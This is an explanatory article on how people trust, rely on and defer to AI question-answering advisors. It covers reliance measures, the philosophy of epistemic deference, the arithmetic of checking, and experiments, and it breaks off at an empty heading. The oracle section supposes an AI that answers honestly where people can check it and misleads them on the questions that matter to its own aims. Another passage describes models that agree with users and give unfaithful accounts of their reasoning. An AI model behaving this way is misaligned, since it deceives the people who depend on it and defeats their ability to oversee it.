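# Human trust in and dependence on machine advisors that answer questions

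## What trust, reliance and dependence mean

A machine advisor is an AI system that answers a person's questions but leaves the decision to them. The kind most people now meet is the chatbot, which runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies to almost any question. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study when people believe such systems, when they act on the replies, and how habitual use affects people's own abilities. Many of the terms these researchers use are older than chatbots, and they still disagree about some of them.

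A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen for a headache. It replies that she should not, because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. Her trust is her expectation that this reply is right, although she cannot be sure of it. She relies on the reply when she acts on it by not taking the ibuprofen. Dependence is reliance that has become hard to give up because skill, habit or alternatives have weakened. She would be dependent if, after a few years of asking such questions, she no longer read the leaflet, had lost touch with her pharmacist and did not know where else to look.

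Trust and reliance often go together, but either can occur alone. Someone whose chatbot advises against taking a pill might believe it and take the pill anyway because the pain is bad, or doubt it and follow the advice because the pharmacy is shut. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It places trust in a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator can trust a machine, intend to use it, and have no time to switch it on. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a gap between attitude and behaviour in an experiment where participants discussed a charitable donation with an advisor.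 They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but their final donations did not differ between AI advice, human advice and no advice.

Dependence concerns a longer stretch of time. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish failures of judgement on single answers from a pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. Somebody using a chatbot for the first time can accept a wrong answer, and somebody who can no longer do sums without a calculator may never get a wrong answer from it. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the loss of arithmetic matters little, because the calculator is reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. They doubt that the same is true of a system that still makes mistakes and that people use for reasoning and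 writing in general.

### Right and wrong advice, accepted or rejected

Whether reliance is good depends on the advice. The advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it, which gives four cases.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

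Over-reliance is accepting the advisor's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Many experiments report how often people agree with the machine, but that figure doesn't distinguish between accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones. Suppose an advisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Anna accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. Ben accepts only 60 of the right answers and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the advisor 80 times, but Anna gets all 100 questions right and Ben gets 60, fewer than the 80 he would have got by accepting every answer.

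People can also agree with an advisor that has had no effect on them. Suppose Clara, working alone, gets 70 of the same 100 questions right, and makes mistakes at the same rate on the questions the advisor gets right as on those it gets wrong. She already agrees with the advisor on 62 questions before seeing any advice, because both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6. An experimenter can see the effect of the advice only on the other 38. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice, then let the person revise, an arrangement known as the judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found this order in 20 of them.

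When researchers have recorded a person's first answer, they can compute two better figures, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of questions on which the person switched, out of those where the person began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share on which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person began right and the advice was wrong. Clara has 24 questions of the first kind and 14 of the second. If she switches on 18 of the 24 and keeps her answer on 7 of the 14, her relative AI reliance is 75% and her relative self-reliance is 50%. She ends with 81 correct answers, 11 more than she got alone and one more than the advisor, even though she gave up half of the right answers that the advisor contradicted.

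Under the definition in the table, Clara over-relied 13 times. She accepted wrong advice on 7 questions she had first answered correctly and on 6 where she had already made the same mistake herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where a person drops a right first answer for wrong advice, so under its definition she over-relied 7 times. Raees and Papangelis found that ten studies took the broader view, ten took the view that builds on first answers, and two considered whether the machine's influence helped or harmed. Two papers' rates of over-reliance may therefore measure different things.

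*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses another test. A user over-relies by trusting the AI where it performs worse than the user would, and under-relies by failing to use it where it performs better. The choice of test affects how harshly people are judged. Someone who always follows an advisor that is right 99 times in 100 will over-rely, in the table's sense, on the one wrong answer, even if nothing about it looked wrong. A sensible policy can therefore still lead to over-reliance, because the label depends on the outcome. Lee and See do little to settle which test to use, since they put "appropriate reliance" in their subtitle but, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out, never defined it.

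### Weight of advice

For numerical questions people can go part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a man guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, an advisor says 500 km, and he settles on 430 km. He has moved 30 km of the 100 km between his guess and the advice, so the weight he gave the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean that he ignored the advice, 0.5 that he averaged the two estimates, and 1 that he adopted the advice.

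The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first guess. If the advisor had said 402 km and the man had moved to 410 km for his own reasons, the weight would be 5. If the advice had matched his guess exactly, the weight would be undefined. Analysts therefore filter or adjust the data. For one summary, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) keeps only rounds in which the advice and the first estimate differ by at least five units, and limits every weight to the range from 0 to 1. These choices affect the averages that papers report.

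*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 37% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description gave no hint of quality, 32% when it suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. People in these experiments typically kept more than half the weight on their own first guess, as Yaniv (2004) had also found in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. Like the agreement rate, however, this measure does not account for whether the advice was right. Someone who moves nine-tenths of the way towards a wrong number gets a weight of 0.9, even if their first guess was closer to the correct answer.

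### Reasons for an answer and reports about the model

A supporting explanation is a reason to think an answer is correct. The chatbot in the medicine case gave one when it said that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. A pharmacist could check this claim, and its truth doesn't depend on who makes it. A self-explanation is a model's own statement of how or why it produced an answer, for example that it compared the known effects of both drugs. Whether that statement is true depends on the computation that produced the answer, so a pharmacist can't check it.

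Faithfulness is the degree to which a self-explanation reflects what determined the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the woman had typed "These two don't mix, do they?" and the model had answered no mainly because her wording suggested that answer. Language models have a known tendency to agree with their users. If she had then asked why, the model might have produced an explanation about having weighed the pharmacology. The answer and the pharmacology would both be correct, but the explanation would be a false account of where the answer came from, and she would have no way to tell. She could be harmed later if her wording suggested that a dangerous combination was safe and the model agreed, with an equally confident explanation.

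Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, observe that language models usually explain their answers without being asked, adding supporting details to factual answers and derivations to mathematical ones. They think this probably comes from training, since developers tune models on human ratings and people tend to prefer longer replies. They stress that such an explanation tells the reader why the answer is correct and does not necessarily reflect how the model arrived at it.

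Readers often mistake a justification of an answer for an account of how the model produced it. The word "because" introduces both, and a derivation in numbered steps looks like a record of the work. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which users were often unaware that a model's explanations could be unfaithful or inconsistent. The mistake is even easier to make with a reasoning trace, the text that some models write before their final answer and that some products display. Biswas and Lin (2026) coded such traces in a large collection of real conversations, and state in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* that the exported text does not reveal internal computation.

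An explanation can also be false. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues on cases where a correct prediction comes with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse. A reader who finds a mistake in the explanation therefore learns less about whether the answer is correct than it may seem.

### Cockpits and control rooms

The terms for misplaced reliance come from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories. Lee and See begin with pilots who trusted an autopilot as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They contrast these cases with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had already called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of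 it "disuse", which they attributed largely to false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people still doing it.

Lee and See also use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust can exceed the system's capability or fall short of it. They use resolution for how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally on capital cities and drug doses, when it is much better on capital cities, has poor resolution.

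The term automation bias dates from the same period. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, divides the errors this bias can cause into omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

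Skitka had 80 students do a simplified flight simulation with 100 events that called for a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. It gave wrong directives for six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Almost a quarter followed all six.

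The students over-relied on the aid when it mattered, but not because they trusted it too much. They estimated that its directives were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. They may have over-relied on it because looking at a gauge took attention away from a continuous tracking task. The aid did no harm on balance, since students with it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

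Later writers have extended the term "automation bias". *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports the bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals, and links it to how people divide their attention. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use the term for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which makes it nearly a synonym for over-reliance.

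### What an advisor that answers in prose adds

Skitka's students had a reliable gauge beside an unreliable aid that did one narrow job. The woman with the headache has only a text box, and the same system that answers her drug question will also draft her letter of complaint and advise her on her marriage. Kim and colleagues note that millions of people already use language models for questions about health, science and current events. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this breadth can create the illusion that a system is competent at everything, and cite evidence that people are poor at predicting a model's failures in one field from its successes in another.

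Chatbots also change how people check answers. A conventional search shows documents that a reader can compare. Biswas and Lin point out that a chatbot may make a claim, name the authority for it and describe the evidence in a single reply. In their example, an answer cites an agency's "official notice" for a deadline but does not supply the notice. A user who then asks "Are you sure?" is asking the source of the claim to confirm it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism, verification and reliance. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and fail to find the error. They add that people busy with a task seldom ask whether a statement is true, and mention the proposal that regular use ends in "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no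 scrutiny.

The two-by-two table, which sorts advice as right or wrong and people as accepting or rejecting it, is also hard to apply to advice written in prose. A long reply can contain correct facts but faulty logic. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to classify a user who accepts a model's argument but not its recommendation. In a conversation, the person may have no initial answer to compare with their final one, because they came with a question and formed a view as they talked, partly in the chatbot's words.

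For questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to change careers, one proposal is to judge reliance by its results. Under this definition, a person over-relies if they follow the model's advice and don't get the outcome they wanted. The definition can be used where no answer key exists, but it would count good advice followed by bad luck as over-reliance, and it might take years to learn how a career change turned out.

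## When it is rational to defer to a better advisor

Deference means accepting another's judgement in place of one's own. One question about it is whether someone who follows a good advisor into a mistake has reasoned badly. Philosophers argued about deference to doctors, scientists and churches well before chatbots existed, and some now apply the same arguments to machines.

### Believing without the evidence

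*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all. For some beliefs, such as relativity, he might never manage it, because his struggle with first-year calculus suggests that he could not follow the case.

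Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's authority. Suppose a cardiologist has good reasons to believe that a drug is safe, and her patient has good reasons to believe that she does. The patient then has a good reason to believe that the drug is safe, even if he could not understand the studies. His evidence concerns the cardiologist, who has done the necessary inquiry, not the drug. If reasons of this kind did not count, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which Hardwig finds paradoxical.

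Hardwig claims that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A layman who insisted on judging everything himself would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. The layman can raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether they are good, so he may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to him. Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, one of whom told him that many of the others would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

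A layman can still refuse to defer if he has reason to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. If experts disagree and he cannot rank them, Hardwig says the layman should suspend judgement or, if he can't, admit that his belief has no rational basis.

Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. When a chatbot tells the woman on warfarin that ibuprofen raises her risk of bleeding, the researchers who studied the drugs have that evidence. She needs some reason to think the chatbot reports their findings accurately. A language model can also write the same kind of sentence with no research behind it, and she may not be able to tell the difference from the reply alone.

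### Adding a reason or replacing one's own

Hardwig leaves open what a person should do with the reasons they already have. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends a strict answer, the pre-emption thesis. When I take someone as an authority, the fact that they believe something replaces my other reasons for or against believing it, rather than adding to them. She adapts the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. My justification for taking someone as an authority is my own conscientious judgement that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. She therefore regards deference as a way of governing oneself, compatible with intellectual autonomy.

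The usual argument for replacing one's own judgment with an advisor's is based on track records. Suppose an advisor gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a user alone gets 70 right, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 63 questions. They disagree on 34, and the advisor is right on 27 of those. A user who always follows the advisor gets 90 right, while one who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin gets about 80, because the coin picks the user's less reliable answer half the time.

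Replacing one's own answer with the advisor's works less well for numerical estimates. Suppose an advisor's estimates of distance are typically off by 10 km and a user's by 20 km, and their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The best policy is to give the advice a weight of 0.8 and the user's own estimate a weight of 0.2. This reduces the typical error to about 8.9 km, slightly better than using the advice alone, because the user's less accurate guess still contains information. On yes-or-no questions, a user can also do better by keeping their own view when they have unusually strong grounds for it, if they can recognise those occasions.

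*Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes another of her conditions, content-independence, under which I would have had reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it. This sounds right for ordinary medical advice. But if a doctor whose advice has always been sound told a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. He can only do that if he has kept enough of his own judgement to notice that the advice is absurd.

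Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), argues that pre-emption gives particularly bad results when the person and the authority already agree. Suppose a student has proved a theorem and then learns that her professor believes it too. Under the pre-emption thesis, the professor's belief replaces the proof as her reason, so she would hold the same true belief but no longer base it on her own understanding.

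### Whether a machine can be an authority

This reasoning about deference assumes that the authority has beliefs. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports Hauswald's argument that an AI system can be an authority in a functional sense because, as with human authorities, there is a gap in knowledge between it and the people who consult it, it is opaque to them, and they defer to it.

Kapania and colleagues, cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), found that users in India often treat AI judgements as correct whatever the stakes.

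Several philosophers resist the comparison. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Termine and Facchini deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. They allow such systems only "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary of their paper from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, points out that testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present systems probably lack. It argues that stretching concepts like testimony to fit machines does little to answer the important questions. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply to a critic with a similar view that a system need not be an expert to be a source of authority, and that AI may be both a scientific instrument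 and an expert.

For a user who wants right answers, an advisor's reliability matters more than whether it counts as an expert. A nurse sensibly accepts a thermometer's reading over her own guess, even though the thermometer has no beliefs. Whether a machine counts as an expert matters more when a user relies on it for other things human experts normally do, such as saying when a question lies outside their field.

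In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but rejects pre-emption for them, in which users replace their own reasons with the system's verdict. He thinks that a system's successes may lead users to assume it has considered everything, including facts that only the user knows. Systems that also shape what people read can make their own mistakes hard to notice. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained verdict has no reasons left to check it against.

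Lange proposes that a system's output should count as a strong reason alongside the user's others. By default the user defers, but she should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of these cases:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

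The woman on warfarin would meet the last condition if she had a stomach ulcer and had not mentioned it. Lange would let her either add the fact to her question or weigh it herself. In the many cases where no condition applies, his rule and pre-emption lead to the same choice and differ mainly in how alert the user has to stay. Lange concedes that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. He thinks narrow medical imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical tests are among the closest.

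### Goldman's five tests

A user still has to work out whether a particular advisor deserves deference. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other without becoming an expert. He thinks Hardwig is too quick to call such trust blind, because a person who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think they are good. He lists five sources of evidence, all of which apply in some form to a machine.

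A novice often cannot judge an expert's premises, which Goldman calls esoteric when the novice has no way to tell whether they are true. The novice can still watch two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a sign, but a weak one, since coached witnesses give them too. They are an even weaker sign with a chatbot, which can be just as quick and fluent when it is wrong. A user can ask two chatbots to criticise each other's answers, but winning the exchange is less informative if a chatbot can write a plausible rebuttal of almost anything. Arguments help most when the user can check a step directly, such as a sum or a quotation.

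**Agreement.** More experts on one side seem to make that side more credible, but Goldman shows that this depends on their independence. His argument uses Bayes' rule, under which a person multiplies the odds on a hypothesis H by the probability of the evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. When experts X and Y both believe H, the multiplier is:

[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)]

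Here P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. The first bracket is the value of X's opinion alone. If Y copies X, Y agrees whether or not H is true, so the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong.

Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the user has no initial view. The odds that its answer is right are then 9 to 1. If an independent chatbot of the same quality agrees, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. But if the second chatbot would agree 95% of the time when the first is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement raises the odds only to about 17 to 1, or 94%. Asking the same model again may add very little evidence. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text,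 so they may also make the same mistakes. A pharmacist or a printed leaflet is likely to be more independent, unless the pharmacist also consulted a chatbot.

**Credentials.** Goldman treats degrees and professional ratings as a form of agreement by other experts, who certify that someone has mastered the field. The nearest equivalents for a machine are test scores, independent evaluations and regulatory approval, which are useful if they cover the task in question. A medical student who passes an exam has usually also shown that she can talk to patients and notice when something is missing from a history. The same score from a language model is weaker evidence of those other abilities, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in a model.

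**Interests.** Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange counts freedom from social and economic pressure among the advantages of AI authorities. This point is more convincing for a hospital's imaging tool than for a commercial chatbot, whose developer may profit when people enjoy using it. Users can find out who owns a system and how the owner makes money, but it is much harder to tell whether those interests affected a particular answer.

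Goldman thinks an expert's **track record** may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's answer when it is given may be able to check it later. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone standing in the right place on the day can see whether it happens. Likewise, a car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can tell whether the repair worked.

An advisor's track record is often easier to check when the advisor is a machine. A user can ask a chatbot fifty questions from a field they know, which a juror cannot do with an expert witness, or keep a note of which recipes and software fixes worked. However, the record may not carry over to harder questions or another field, and an update can change the system. Some advice also never produces a clear result. For example, someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice will not find out what would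 have happened if they had stayed.

Goldman has novices assess the experts because novices are badly placed to settle the disputed issue themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that they are badly placed, but proposes giving up the problem as he framed it. A machine's good track record on similar questions can justify deferring to it even if the user doesn't understand how it works, but a user who has no access to such a record has much weaker grounds for deferring.

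### The arithmetic of checking

Checking each answer from a well-tested advisor against one's own knowledge can introduce as many errors as it corrects. Suppose an advisor answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A user who accepts every answer also gets 900. Another user spots half of the 100 errors and finds the right answer to 70% of those, so she corrects 35 and gains 3.5 percentage points. But she will also replace some right answers with wrong ones. If she does this 35 times, on about 3.9% of the 900 right answers, her accuracy falls back to 90%.

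In general, checking improves accuracy only if:

share of right answers wrongly overridden < (1 − a) × d × r ÷ a

where a is the advisor's accuracy, d the share of its errors that the user spots, and r the share of those she then answers correctly. With d at 50% and r at 70%, the limits are:

| Advisor's accuracy | Gain from repaired errors | Limit on wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 points | 8.75% |
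| 90% | 3.5 points | about 3.9% |
| 99% | 0.35 points | about 0.35% |

To do better than deferring to an advisor that is right 90% of the time, a user must repair its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils its right ones. With a 99% advisor, she must repair them at more than 99 times that rate. Clara, from the earlier example, also avoided 35% of her 80% advisor's errors, and she stayed just under the limit by spoiling 7.5% of its right answers.

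The calculation assumes that the user checks answers using only her own knowledge. A user who opens the leaflet or runs the computer program will wrongly reject far fewer correct answers, and may easily stay under the limit. The calculation also assumes that d and r are the same for every advisor, although the few errors a very good advisor makes may be harder to spot.

An advisor's accuracy on some questions can also be far from its average. If the 90% advisor is right only 60% of the time on drug doses, the limit for those questions is about 23%. A user who knows where the advisor is weak can therefore check those answers and accept the rest.

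The calculation counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do more harm than others. The woman on warfarin may bleed if she believes the chatbot when it wrongly tells her a painkiller is safe, whereas wrongly rejecting a safe one only prolongs her headache. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the limit with the 90% advisor rises from 3.9% to about 39%, and a fairly inaccurate checker does more good than harm.

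The calculation leaves out the effort of checking and the benefit to other users. When millions of people use the same system, one error can reach all of them, and a user who catches and reports it helps the rest. She bears all the harm from her own false alarms but gets only a small part of that benefit, so checking could be worthwhile for users as a whole even when it is not worthwhile for her. Her ability to spot errors may also weaken without practice. If the share she spots falls from 50% to 25%, the possible gain from checking the 90% advisor halves to 1.75 points. Deferring then looks even more sensible, although she has become worse at noticing when it is a mistake.

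### Checking as a choice about effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that over-reliance often results from a choice. Many other accounts treat it as a failure of thinking, in which people take mental shortcuts or anchor on the machine's answer. The paper borrows a framework from behavioural economics in which people weigh, largely without noticing, the effort and time each strategy takes against the accuracy or reward it brings. A person can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by doing it alone or verifying the AI's answer. On this account, people check the answer when they think the benefit is worth the effort and time.

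By the arithmetic above, checking is often not worth the time. If each right answer is worth £1, repairing the 90% advisor's errors gains at most 3.5 pence per question, before subtracting any losses from wrong overrides. With the 99% advisor, the gain is about a third of a penny. Few people would spend a minute on that, but if a right answer is worth £1,000, the same check of the 90% advisor could be worth £35. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly note that people rarely choose a suggested automatic reply for an important email to their boss.

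On this account, explanations might fail to help because checking an explanation of an answer about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage. An explanation should help when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore predict that explanations will reduce over-reliance more on harder tasks, and that over-reliance will fall as explanations become easier to understand. They tested the account in five maze experiments and report support for it.

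The framework is a theory of how people choose on average, and those choices can still be bad. People act on perceived costs and benefits, so a user who believes that a 90% accurate advisor is 99% accurate will undervalue checking by a factor of ten. Vasconcelos and colleagues also leave out trust and the satisfaction of doing a task oneself, which could both change the decision. A user also can't easily know what a check will find before doing it.

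### An oracle that only answers questions

The case for deference grows stronger as advisors improve, and the extreme example is a machine far more capable than any human expert. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses an "oracle", a powerful AI system that its makers confine to answering questions. The idea is appealing because people keep control of what happens. The oracle can recommend a drug or an economic policy, but someone else has to act on the recommendation.

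The objection is that an oracle then has influence through the trust of the people who ask it. If a government adopts whatever policy the oracle recommends, it makes little practical difference that officials sign the orders. Years of good answers would give officials reason to defer more often. If the advisor were right 99.9% of the time and officials were as able to spot and repair errors as before, overriding more than about 35 right answers in every 100,000 would make them less accurate than always deferring.

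That calculation assumes that errors are accidental. An oracle with aims of its own could answer truthfully on everything people could check and mislead them on the few questions that mattered most to those aims. Until it misled them, its track record, Goldman's best test, would look the same as an honest oracle's. Under Zagzebski's content-independence, people who accepted it as an authority would have reason to believe whichever answer it gave. Lange's conditions offer some protection, but only if somebody can still recognise a recurring error or has evidence that the oracle overlooked.

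The objection is weaker when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. A mathematician can check each step of a proof without trusting whoever supplied it, and an engineer can test a new alloy before building a bridge with it. The objection is stronger for advice about whether to start a war or reorganise an economy, where people may not learn whether the answer was right until they have acted on it.

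## Experiments in which people can ask a machine for the answer

Experiments that compare machine advisors with human ones have given conflicting results. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people often give more weight to an algorithm's judgement than to a person's, and called this algorithm appreciation.

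Later work suggests that whether people resist algorithms or rely on them too much depends on the setting. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, review studies in which people resisted algorithms more on subjective tasks than on objective ones, and less when they could adjust the output a little. They also cite an experiment in which giving people more freedom over the final decision led them to over-rely on an algorithm that performed badly.

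### Machine advisors against human ones

Fu and Hanaki ran an experiment at Osaka University comparing advice from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, with advice from a fellow student. They gave 87 students 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some, an early language model called GPT-2 had written others, and the rest began with human text and ended with GPT-2's. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw one piece of advice, and estimated again. The advice came from ChatGPT for 45 students and from a fellow student for the other 42. On average, the students moved 59% of the way towards ChatGPT's estimates and 33% of the way towards a fellow student's.

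The quality of the advice does not explain this difference. ChatGPT's estimates were off by an average of 27.9 percentage points, the fellow students' by 28.1, and the students' own first estimates by about 29. When advice is about as accurate as a person's own estimate, the best weight to give it is about 0.5, so the students gave too little weight to each other's advice and slightly too much to ChatGPT's.

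In 2025 Fu and Hanaki tested 133 more students and added advice from linguists. The students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.551, ChatGPT's 0.505 and that of students from earlier sessions 0.322. The linguists' advice was slightly less accurate than ChatGPT's, but the linguists, unlike the students, were not paid for accuracy. The students never saw the true percentages during the task, so they had to judge the advisors mostly by their descriptions. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that hints about an advisor's quality were the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice.

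People can underuse advice even when they know how good the advisor is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people made perceptual judgements with help from seven artificial advisors. Some advisors were more accurate than the participant and some less, some were overconfident or too cautious, and one was similar to the participant. The researchers compared each person's choices with a statistical model of how best to combine the participant's judgement with the advisor's. Their benchmark for the influence of an equally accurate advisor is about 0.5, and they expect a more accurate one to have more.

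Participants relied on the advisors to different degrees, and the advice generally made them more accurate. They still gained much less than they could have, especially with the best advisors. One reason was that they gave too much weight to their own judgement. They also didn't consistently apply what they knew about an advisor to each decision. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) likens this to thinking that an advisor knows more on average, but not in this particular case. The problem persisted when the researchers told participants how accurate they and the advisor were, so not knowing the advisor's quality can't fully explain it.

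### How under-use and over-use can both occur

The experiments in Osaka and Milan seem to conflict with those in which people copy a chatbot's mistakes. One likely reason is that the Osaka students had already committed to an estimate when the advice arrived, so they could give that estimate too much weight. People who can ask a chatbot at the start may never form an answer of their own to overvalue.

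Researchers also often measure under-use as an average over all the advice, but count over-reliance only where the advice is wrong, so the same person can appear to do both. Suppose an advisor gets 90 of 100 questions right, and Daniel follows 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. He rejects 18 right answers and accepts 8 wrong ones. He would do better to follow the advisor more often, yet he also accepts most of its mistakes. He is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so trusting it more or less overall would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

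### Puzzles with an assistant that was secretly right or wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, to study what people do when they can ask a chatbot for the answer or ignore it. Their theory takes the common division of thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2", and adds a "System 3" for reasoning that happens in a machine. They distinguish cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the machine's answer with little scrutiny, from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it.

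Participants tried to solve seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

Some participants had a chat window connected to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give a short rationale for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. These participants could ask it as much or as little as they liked, and they typed the final answer themselves. Because the instructions fixed the assistant's answers, the results don't depend on how well GPT-4o can solve such puzzles.

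The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom had the assistant. Those 238 consulted it on 54.4% of the puzzles where it was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| People without the assistant | 45.8% |
| People with the assistant, where it was right | 71.0% |
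| People with the assistant, where it was wrong | 31.5% |

Right answers from the assistant raised accuracy by 25.2 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 14.3 points. The scores with the assistant include puzzles on which people never consulted it.

The second figure measures the harm from wrong answers better than the 79.8% does, because many participants who followed a wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway. People without the assistant missed more than half of the puzzles, and the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of themselves. If the assistant affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, getting a wrong answer from it lowered their chance of being right by about 27 percentage points, and roughly a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would have been right without it.

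### How accurate the assistant has to be

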